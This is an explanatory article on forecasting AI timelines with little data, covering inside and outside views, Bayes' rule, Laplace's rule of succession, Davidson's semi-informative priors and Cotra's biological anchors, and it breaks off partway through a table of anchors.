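# Forecasting AI developments with limited data: priors from expert judgement and theory

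## What forecasters do when there are no outcomes to learn from

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate when artificial intelligence systems will reach particular abilities and what will follow. Governments, companies and safety researchers use these estimates to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Some of the work is ordinary forecasting, such as estimating how much computing power developers will buy next year or what score the best model will get on an existing test. But many of the questions people care about most concern things nobody has seen yet. The best known is when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly an AI that matches people across a very wide range of work.

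For questions like that, a forecaster has to build an *a priori model*, a model of AI progress whose author chooses both its structure and its numbers before observing the outcome it forecasts.

Take one such question. When will an AI system first be able to do the whole job of a software engineer?

### Why past data cannot settle it

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in the textbook section *1.4 Forecasting data and methods*, say that quantitative forecasting requires two conditions to hold: numerical data about the past must exist, and it must be reasonable to assume that some of the past pattern will continue. Electricity demand, for example, easily meets both conditions.

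Forecasters once had decades of data on a famous question about AI, which was when a chess program would overtake Garry Kasparov. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 AI textbook, plotted the Elo ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line. (An Elo rating is calculated from a player's results against other rated players.) Russell and Norvig predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997, and one did. The case was about as favourable for forecasting as possible, because humans and machines were rated on the same scale, the record went back thirty years, and the target was a rating that a living person already held.

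The software engineer question offers much less, partly because the event can happen only once. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can score forecasters on how well they predict AGI, because it has not arrived. People seem to need that scoring. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky (1977) discuss in *Intuitive Prediction*, people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time, but typically missed it more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did not have this problem, which Kahneman and Tversky attribute to repetition and to the feedback that follows every forecast.

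The fact that the event hasn't happened yet is, by itself, little help in predicting when it will. The record so far is equally consistent with arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2068.

Forecasters also lack an agreed measure of progress. AI researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, but models can get close to the top score on a benchmark long before they have the abilities a forecaster cares about. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Human experts score around 90%, and later models have clustered in the high 80s. A forecaster who extended that trend would have learned when models would reach the top of MMLU, but little about when they would replace an engineer. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system that beats people in 80% of domains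 could be very near general competence or very far from it, depending on the other 20%.

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *1.1 What can be forecast?*, also consider whether a forecast can affect the thing being forecast. AI forecasts probably can. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and pessimistic ones may drive both away. Moore's law began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, and became a schedule that the chip industry worked to.

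In late 2026, forecasters have many benchmarks and trend lines, including the length of tasks AI agents can complete. But most of these cover only a few years, and models already score at or near the maximum on many tests. The main forecasting targets, including AGI, remain unresolved.

### Stating the target

A *target* is the event or quantity being forecast, together with the rule that decides whether it has happened. OTexts' *1.6 The basic steps in a forecasting task* says that defining the problem is often the hardest step in forecasting. To forecast when AI will be able to do a software engineer's whole job, for example, a forecaster has to decide whether the job includes interviewing customers and arguing about priorities, whether the AI must cost less than the engineer, how often it may fail, and whether a demonstration inside the developer's own laboratory counts or other firms must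 be able to buy the system.

The last of these alone can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment a capability first exists from its deployment in widely used products, and both from the point where it measurably changes the economy. After American factories began to adopt electricity, sector-wide productivity gains took another two to four decades. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. (Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the length of that particular lag may not carry over.)

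The wording of a question also affects forecasts, even when the achievement it describes sounds much the same. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. On the face of it, a machine that can do every task can do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and built one from whatever the question brought to mind.

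Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the governance researcher Allan Dafoe's criteria for a good forecasting target: it should be well defined, objectively and unambiguously checkable, likely to resolve in the near term, and informative about the kind of progress that decision makers care about. These criteria are in tension. "An AI passes this particular coding exam by June" does well on the first three but is perhaps not very informative, while "an AI can do an engineer's job" is more informative but vaguer, harder to check and less likely to resolve soon. Forecasting websites have to choose targets they can check, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this biases their forecasts toward earlier dates, because a narrower target is easier to meet.

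### The outside view and the inside view

Once forecasters have chosen a target, they can estimate it from the details of the case (the inside view) or from how similar cases turned out (the outside view). Kahneman illustrates the distinction in *Beware the ‘inside view’* with a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own guess had been in that range, how comparable teams had fared. About 40% had never finished. The rest had taken between seven and ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

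The team based its first estimate on the *inside view*, looking at its own plan, the chapters already written and the chapters still to write. The expert's second answer came from the *outside view*, which sets the details aside and looks at what happened in similar cases. These cases are the *reference class*, and the frequency of an outcome among them is the *base rate*. The base rate here was one man's recollection, and Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives a rough idea of where the answer lies, and can show when an inside view is far from it.

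People tend to neglect the outside view even when it is available. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace this to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique, which leads to over-optimistic forecasts. LessWrong's *inside outside view* notes that "outside view" can now mean more than an estimate from a class of similar cases.

For the software engineer, a forecaster taking the inside view would go through the job's tasks, ask which ones AI systems can already do, and estimate how quickly the remainder is shrinking. The outside view needs a reference class, which is hard to choose. It could be occupations that machines have taken over, ambitious research goals in computer science, or dates that AI researchers have announced in the past. Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the trade-off between having more cases and having more similar ones with a publisher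 predicting a novel's sales. Using all hardcover novels gives the publisher plenty of data, but about books that may have little in common with this one. The same author's earlier books resemble it more closely, but there are few of them, and the new book's sales may well fall outside their range.

Kahneman and Tversky conceded in 1977 that some forecasting problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record of past outcomes. Their example was the date by which researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Forecasters can sometimes predict a related quantity that does have a record. The cost of developing a new product has few precedents, for example, but there are many for the percentage by which developers exceed their budgets. An AI forecaster could similarly ask how late ambitious technical projects usually run, although this requires a planned completion date.

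Kahneman and Tversky also give a way of combining the two views:

estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between the expert's past predictions and the outcomes, so 0 means the predictions were worthless and 1 means they were perfect. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. They suggested the procedure but had not tested it systematically.

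A publisher can estimate *r* from old sales figures, but no comparable record exists for the first arrival of an AI that can do an engineer's job. The forecast can depend heavily on *r*. Suppose the reference class gives a wait of 40 years and the inside view gives 5 (both numbers are invented). The combined forecast is 12 years if *r* is 0.8 and 33 years if *r* is 0.2.

### Bayes' rule

Evidence does arrive, of course, even when outcomes do not. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which it should change a forecaster's mind.

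A *prior* is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. A *likelihood* is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, or if it is false. Kahneman and Tversky explicitly distinguish priors from base rates. A base rate is information about how similar cases turned out, and a prior may rest on that information, a theory or a hunch.

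For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, the rule is:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) × P(not *H*)]

Let *H* be "an AI will be able to do the whole job of a software engineer by 2035", and let *E* be a new system that completes a month-long programming project without help. Suppose the chance of seeing *E* by now is 60% if *H* is true and 20% if it is false, so the evidence is three times as likely under *H*. A forecaster who started at 50% moves to

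0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

A sceptic who started at 5% moves to

0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14.

The arithmetic is easier in odds, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by three. The sceptic starts at 1 to 19, goes to 3 to 19, then 9 to 19, then 27 to 19, and so needs three pieces of evidence to pass 50%.

| Pieces of evidence seen | Forecaster who began at 50% | Sceptic who began at 5% |
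|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 75% | 14% |
| 2 | 90% | 32% |
| 3 | 96% | 59% |

Both people have reasoned correctly from the same facts, yet after one piece of evidence they are 61 percentage points apart, up from 45. One forecaster's odds are still 19 times the other's, and they will stay that way however much evidence the two share. Their percentages do eventually converge as evidence accumulates. Ten such pieces would take even the sceptic above 99.9%, and where either of them started would then hardly matter. A forecaster of daily rainfall has that much evidence, but a forecaster of AGI might have only two or three pieces, in which case the prior largely decides the forecast.

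Two or three may be generous. The multiplication only works if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once you know whether *H* is true, seeing one tells you nothing more about the others. Three high scores from one model on similar coding tests are far from independent.

The factor of three is itself a judgement. Benchmark questions sometimes leak into models' training data. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could correctly guess a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test. A sceptic who suspects a similar leak with the month-long project might think the evidence only 1.2 times as likely under *H*, and would move from 5% to about 6%.

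### Where priors come from, and two kinds of model

If a forecast depends this heavily on the prior, the source of the prior matters. Forecasters can use base rates, which show how often similar efforts have succeeded and how long they took. They can also use theory. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary of the debate, people who believe that today's methods need only more computing power and data expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Forecasters can also ask experts for a probability directly, though the experts presumably draw on base rates and theories too. A single model often combines all three sources.

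The model around the prior can be quantitative or qualitative. The research questions listed in the Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a two-round survey of an expert panel, include finding the best models of both kinds. A *quantitative a priori model* uses a rule to turn numerical inputs into a date or a probability. For example, if an AI that can do the engineer's job needs 1,000 times the training computation of today's largest systems, and that computation keeps growing fourfold a year, the low end of the range that Sarma and colleagues report for leading models since 2010, then the wait is log 1,000 / log 4, or about five years. If the AI needs a million times the computation instead, the wait is about ten years.

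A *qualitative a priori model* sets out which factors matter, how they affect one another and in what order events should happen, without attaching numbers. For the same question, it might predict that AI systems will take over well-specified programming first, then checking other people's code, and only later deciding what to build. It might also predict that a shortage of training data would delay the later steps more than the early ones. The model gives no dates, but observers can still check it, because it would be wrong if an AI became good at deciding what to build while still failing at routine code.

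Textbooks define "qualitative" differently, which can be confusing. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos use the word for methods that forecasters must use when no relevant data exist, even if the answer is a number. By that standard the five-year calculation is partly qualitative, because its factor of 1,000 is a guess, although its growth rate comes from measurement. Kahneman and Tversky saw the same mixture in mathematical forecasting generally, since people use intuition to choose the variables, their weights and the starting values.

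## Priors from base rates and from past failure

The simplest forecast of AGI would use only the fact that researchers have been trying to build it since 1956 and haven't succeeded. Most people date the field from a workshop held at Dartmouth College that year. An old formula turns a run of failures like this into a probability. It gives a poor answer for AGI, but the better methods are corrected versions of it.

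### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, even after only three days, which can't be right. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance *p* of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Applying Bayes' rule to *N* sunrises then gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) for the next one. This is the same as dividing sunrises by days after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

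For AGI, every trial so far has failed. If each calendar year counts as a trial, the chance of success in the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). The years from 1956 to 2019 make 64 failures, so the chance for the following year is 1/66. If that year fails too, the chance drops to 1/67, and so on. The probability of 16 more failures in a row is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80,

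which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts from this calculation and rejects it. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. At *n* = 0 the formula gives 1/2, so a member of the Dartmouth workshop who used it would have put a 50% chance on AGI within a year and 91% within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. A forecast that starts out far too optimistic will still be too optimistic 64 failures later, because only those failures have lowered it.

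The early forecasts also depend on the length of a trial. With monthly trials, the chance of AGI in the field's first year is 1 − 1/13, or 92%, compared with 50% for yearly trials, although both calculations use the same evidence about AI. The choice makes almost no difference to the forecast for 2036, which is about 20% either way, because by then there have been so many failures that the starting assumption has little effect. This agreement may make the 20% seem more reliable than it is.

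Davidson illustrates the same mistake with a building that has been standing for a month. Someone who reasons as Laplace did will guess that it will stand for about another month, even though we knew before it was built that most buildings last far longer.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. His method keeps Laplace's repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four things that the calculation above took for granted:

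- The *first-trial probability*, *f*, is the chance of success on the first trial, before anyone has seen a failure. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes*, *v*, controls how slowly the forecaster moves away from *f* as failures accumulate. Laplace's value is 1.
- The *start date* is the point from which failures count. Failing to build AGI in 1820 tells a forecaster very little.
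- The *trial definition* is the unit of effort that makes up one trial, such as a year or a certain amount of research.

He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because the inputs come from common sense and rough historical comparisons and use no details of AI research. (Strictly speaking it is a posterior, since it already takes the failures into account. It is a prior with respect to all the other evidence.)

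The formula for the next trial takes only a few lines to derive. To describe uncertainty about *p*, Davidson uses a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose height is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1) and whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* is the number of imaginary successes before the start date and *b* the number of imaginary failures. So *a* = *v*, and because the average must equal *f*, *a* + *b* = *v*/*f*. Each real failure has probability 1 − *p*, so by Bayes' rule *n* failures multiply the curve by (1 − *p*)^*n*. That gives another beta distribution, with *b* + *n* in place of *b*, and its average is

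chance on the next trial = *v* / (*v*/*f* + *n*).

With *f* = 1/2 and *v* = 1 this is Laplace's 1/(*n* + 2) again.

For yearly trials, Davidson prefers *f* = 1/300 and *v* = 1. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%, which is about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

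In this version, the 64 failures lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries wouldn't be surprised that it hasn't arrived after six decades. Davidson concludes that in his model, a forecast much below 5% has to come mainly from a low *f*, meaning a belief, before anybody tried, that AGI would be extremely hard. This goes against the common argument that AGI must be very unlikely to arrive soon because people have tried for ages and failed. The failures can, however, rule out very high forecasts. With yearly trials from 1956 and *v* = 1, no value of *f* puts the chance of AGI by 2036 above 20%.

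Two people who agree on *f* can still react differently to failure if they choose different values of *v*. Suppose both start with an annual chance of 1/100 and then see 50 failures. With *v* = 10 the chance barely moves, to 1/105. With *v* = 1 it falls to 1/150, and with *v* = 0.1 to 1/600. A high *v* suits a forecaster who knows fairly well how hard the task is from many closely similar cases, while a very low one suits somebody who thinks the task is either easy or nearly impossible. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. The choice within that range hardly matters, since at *f* = 1/300 the forecast is 3.6% with *v* = 0.5 and 4.2% with *v* = 1.

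The start date matters less than one might expect. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC, and starting there cuts the forecast to 0.22% if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress, measured by growth in French income per head, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 add up to only 139 modern ones, and the forecast goes back up to 3.1%. Starting in 2000, when a large buyer could first afford computing power comparable to a human brain's, gives 4.8%.

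### Choosing reference classes

The forecast depends heavily on the remaining parameter, *f*. It is easier to estimate how likely AGI was to arrive in the first hundred years of work than to judge directly whether *f* should be 1/300 or 1/1000. For *v* = 1, that probability is 100/(1/*f* + 99).

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, given none in the first 64 years |
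|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.5% |

Davidson uses four reference classes to narrow this down. The one he considers most relevant is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 such achievements, which took a median of 75 years, but he leaves out projects that failed, and a full list would look less encouraging. Allowing for this, he suggests a 25% chance of success in the first century, which gives *f* = 1/300. His optimistic reading is a 50% chance in 50 years (*f* of about 1/50), and he thinks anything below 3% in a century (*f* of about 1/3000) would be unreasonable.

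Davidson also considers the technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, to check whether his method predicts too many breakthroughs. Suppose ten of them would transform society. If *f* were high for all ten, the model would predict many world-changing inventions in the next decade. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 on average, which he calculates requires *f* to be below 1/100. A third class consists of past developments that transformed work and society. If history contains two of those, and the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, then *f* for AGI should be below 1/130, because AGI is less likely than a transformative development of any kind.

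The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts, a research group, looked at how long notable conjectures stayed open and found that an unsolved one has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson considers this the least informative of the four classes, because proving a conjecture probably isn't much like building AGI. This is a severe case of the trade-off between many cases and similar cases that Kahneman and Tversky described in their publisher example.

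Davidson considered these figures together, without a formula, and settled on a range for *f* from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He describes all the arguments as fairly weak and says that someone could reasonably choose numbers that differ from his by a factor of three or more. Reviewers of the report proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead cheaply into gold, and the time from a technology's conception to its realisation, as with computers from Babbage to Turing. Davidson did not work out what values of *f* these would give, though the ancient ambitions would presumably lower it a great deal.

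The value of *f* should describe what someone could reasonably have believed in 1956, but everyone choosing it today knows how the next several decades went. If that knowledge has already led a forecaster to choose a lower *f*, then updating on the 64 failures counts them twice.

### Counting effort instead of years

So far, a year in the 1960s, when a handful of laboratories worked on AI, has counted as much as a year in the 2010s. Davidson therefore also defines trials by research effort, with each trial being a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years since the field began. If he had given every researcher-year the same chance of success, the field's exponential growth would have put nearly all the probability within a period of about 20 years. That would be a strangely precise belief for someone with little idea of how hard AGI is.

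The percentage version has some support in economics. A standard model of research says that technology improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δLA*^*φ*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, *δ* is a constant, and *φ* is less than 1. Integrating gives *A* proportional to *R*^(1/(1 − *φ*)), where *R* is the total of researcher-years. So every 1% increase in *R* raises the level of technology by the same percentage, however far the field has already come. If each 1% improvement in AI technology is equally likely to produce AGI, each 1% increase in *R* is as well.

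Davidson sets the new first-trial probability by assuming that the yearly forecast was right for a field growing at a typical rate. He takes that rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research effort from 1930 to 2014. AI research has grown faster, with peer-reviewed papers increasing by about 11% a year over two decades, according to his preferred source. At that rate, each calendar year contains about 2.5 typical years' worth of trials, so the first 64 years count as 159 and the next 16 as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or about 8%.

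The same approach works for computation, with a trial defined as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to train a single AI system. To convert between research and computation, Davidson uses an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, an image recognition test. The computation needed for a given score fell 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total researcher-years in AI roughly doubled. He therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. The forecast then depends on how much developers spend. If the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, the chance of AGI is about 7%, and if it costs $100 billion, about 13%. His central figure for computation is 15% because he averages these with versions that use estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution. Some of those versions start counting trials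 so late that they include almost no failures.

| Trial | Low *f* | Central *f* | High *f* | High *f*, late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Each figure is the probability of AGI by 2036. The probabilities are higher in the lower rows because research and computation were growing fast and Davidson expected them to keep growing, which would mean more trials in the remaining years. A forecaster who already considered that growth when choosing *f* should stay closer to the top row.

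### Mixing the rules

Nobody knows which row is right, so Davidson takes a weighted average of the different versions of the rule. The weights have to change with each failure, because a rule that gave AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020 has done worse than one that didn't.

Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to *f* = 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, with yearly trials and *v* = 1. Under these values, the probability of the next 64 years passing without AGI was 12%, 61% and 94%, respectively. Reweighting the values in proportion to these probabilities gives weights of 7%, 36% and 56%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% under the original weights.

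In his central estimate, Davidson starts with 30% on each of the three trial definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible. Allowing for impossibility means that a more optimistic starting assumption can lead to a lower forecast. If impossibility starts with a weight of 20% and the rest goes to a yearly rule with *f* = 1/10, the weight on impossibility rises to 67% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%. Starting with the more cautious *f* = 1/50 gives a higher forecast, 7.9%, because the past failures were less surprising and so are weaker evidence that AGI is impossible.

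The overall result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Setting several inputs low at once gives 1% by 2036, and setting several high gives 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies AI trends, puts the date at which the cumulative chance reaches 10% at about 2044, and the median beyond 2100. (The explainer also gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. It is 1/300, and 4% is the forecast for 2036 that follows from it. An *f* of 4% would give a forecast of about 15%.)

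The economist Robin Hanson was one of the academic reviewers of the work before publication. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the beginning, with papers whose readers have to dig for them. The version that Davidson published three months later has a table of the main inputs near the start and makes clear that he set the weights by intuition. An online tool lets readers substitute their own inputs. The mathematics in a model like this is useful mostly for keeping a set of judgements consistent with each other, but an 8% estimate produced this way deserves no more confidence than the judgements do.

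### Why the forecast has fallen since 2021

Nobody had built AGI, as Davidson defines it, by the end of 2025, which makes 70 failures and leaves ten of the original 16 years. The yearly rule with *f* = 1/300 now gives 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%, which rises to 2.9% if all of 2036 is counted. The chance has therefore fallen from about 4% to about 3%. Davidson calculated in advance that five more years without AGI would lower the probability from his full mixture from 8.0% to 4.6%.

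The yearly rule's probability of AGI by 2036 has fallen almost entirely because less time is left. The six extra failures are only slight evidence that AGI is difficult, and they lowered the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/370. A new 16-year forecast made at the start of 2026 would give 4.2%, the same as the old one.

Over the same period, most forecasters moved the other way, towards earlier dates, because of what AI systems had learned to do. The yearly rule doesn't take these advances into account, so 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, counts as one more failure, just as 1974 does.

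Davidson deliberately leaves out benchmark scores, trends in ability and the opinions of AI researchers. He asks what someone could reasonably believe about when AGI will arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only, once a year, how much research and computation had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. Leaving out the other evidence can make near-term probabilities too high, which Davidson lists among the method's weaknesses. In 2021, for example, it was fairly clear that AGI would not arrive within a year or two, but the person in isolation had no way of knowing that.

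The number is therefore a starting point. If a forecaster begins at 3% and thinks the progress since 2020 was ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, Bayes' rule raises the forecast to about 24%. With a factor of three, it rises only to 8 or 9%. The base rates don't help the forecaster choose the factor. A forecaster who begins with the computation version also shouldn't count growth in training computation as new evidence, because the prior already includes it.

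### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, called the prior "useless". The commenter argued that no clear-cut event counts as the first trial, so the first trial has no sensible probability, and certainly not one that bears on all the later trials.

This is a fair objection to the model's assumptions about how AI research works. Research isn't a series of separate attempts with the same chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, yet the yearly rule gives that first year a higher probability than any later year.

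Davidson's main reply is that the trials are dispensable. With *v* = 1, and *b* standing for 1/*f* − 1, the model implies that the probability of AGI needing more than *n* years of effort is *b*/(*b* + *n*), and the probability of its arriving in exactly the *n*th year is

*b* / [(*b* + *n* − 1)(*b* + *n*)].

This is a beta-geometric distribution. A forecaster can adopt it directly, as a belief about the total effort that AGI requires, without imagining any trials. Choosing *f* = 1/300 then means giving even odds that AGI takes more than 299 years of work. The forecast for 2036 is the probability that AGI takes between 64 and 80 years of effort, divided by the probability that it takes more than 64. That comes to 1 − 363/379, the same 4% as before.

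I think this resolves the worry that the first trial is undefined. But it also removes the original reason for using this curve, as Davidson acknowledges, so he has to show that other reasonable curves would give similar answers. He claims they would change the forecast by less than a factor of two, as long as the forecaster's view of how hard AGI is stays the same.

He tested this on a model in which AGI needs several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. The annual chance of finishing is close to zero in the early years, rises for some decades and then slowly declines, which is much more realistic. With the chance of AGI in the first century held at about 25%, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. If the achievements must come in order, the annual chance is within a factor of two of the simple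 model's after about 50 years. Even a constant annual chance of 1/300, with no learning from failure, gives only 5.2%.

These results are fairly reassuring about the shape of the curve, although Davidson says his argument isn't conclusive. He discusses the assumption of repeated trials further in his response to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. However, all the tests assume that nobody knows how many of the achievements are already complete, so it is always possible that only one is missing. If a forecaster is sure that three are missing, that they are independent, and that researchers have been failing at each since 1956, even Laplace's generous rule gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, by 2036. Information about partial progress can change the forecast much more than the choice of curve does.

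The curve also has a very long tail. With *f* = 1/300 and *v* = 1, it leaves a 3% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort. This suits a forecaster who has no idea of an upper limit but works badly for one who does. Suppose someone is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 arithmetic operations of training computation, and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. If each tenfold increase is a trial, the long tail takes up most of the remaining 10%, so the model has to put more than half of all the probability below 10^23, close to the bottom of the range, even though the forecaster had no such belief. For such cases, Davidson recommends a distribution that gives every tenfold increase between the two limits the same probability.

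## Priors from theories of what AI progress needs

Davidson's semi-informative prior treats AGI as something that any unit of effort might produce. A forecaster with a theory about what AGI needs can be more specific. The usual theory, as in the software engineer example, is that AGI needs a certain amount of training computation, and the forecaster estimates the year in which developers will have that much.

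The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so most of these forecasts use *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms since a base year. If the largest systems have effective compute *C*, the target needs *R*, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

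years to wait = log(*R*/*C*) / log *g*.

The oldest forecasts of this kind compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists several. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. But a computer as fast as a brain still has to learn what a brain knows, and these forecasts left out the resources needed to train it.

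### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, as Davidson did, estimated that cost in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knows how much computation such a model needs. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra asked how much computation it took to produce a brain. She counts this in several ways, which she calls biological anchors. Most of them start from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.

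The *lifetime anchor* estimates how much computation a brain does while a child grows up. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, which at 10^15 FLOP per second gives 10^24 FLOP. That is only about ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubted that machines would learn as efficiently as children. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take a person roughly 100 lifetimes to read. She therefore raised the median a thousandfold, a figure she describes as somewhat arbitrary. She also cut off the lowest values, because a company would probably have trained a transformative model already if so little compute were enough. Together, these changes moved the median to 10^28 FLOP.

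At the other extreme, the *evolution anchor* is the total computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra takes this period to be about 10^16 seconds. She assumes an average population of 10^21 animals, each with roughly the nervous system of a nematode worm and performing 10^4 FLOP per second, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP.

The three *neural network anchors* have most of the weight. They ask what it would cost to train a network about as powerful as a brain using the methods of 2020:

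training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra sets *F* at about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for less efficient design. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. She estimates it at about 3 × 10^14, based on the usual ratio of computation to parameters. *KP*^*α* is the number of training examples. Cotra estimates *K* and *α* from theory and from experiments on smaller models. With her *α* of about 0.8, doubling the parameters requires about 1.7 times as many examples.

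*H* is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while a model learning to run a company might wait years. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split the range into short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about 12 days) and long ones (up to 32 years).

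Long training horizons seem necessary if a transformative model must be able to master new skills over months, because evolution shaped that ability over whole generations. But skills learned over short periods may carry over to longer ones. For example, a game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program played it well after training with a horizon of about two minutes.

The *genome anchor* uses the same formula with a long horizon, but replaces the parameter count with the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10^8. Evolution, after all, searched over compact genomes and not over every connection in the brain. Cotra checked this idea on a smaller problem. Mice have genomes of about the same size as ours, and she considered a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain, running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, that learns new video games as quickly as people do. With one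 hour-long example for each byte, training needs

10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 ≈ 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP,

which she estimated would cost $2.25 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this quickly and failed, which suggested that the genome anchor was too cheap.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
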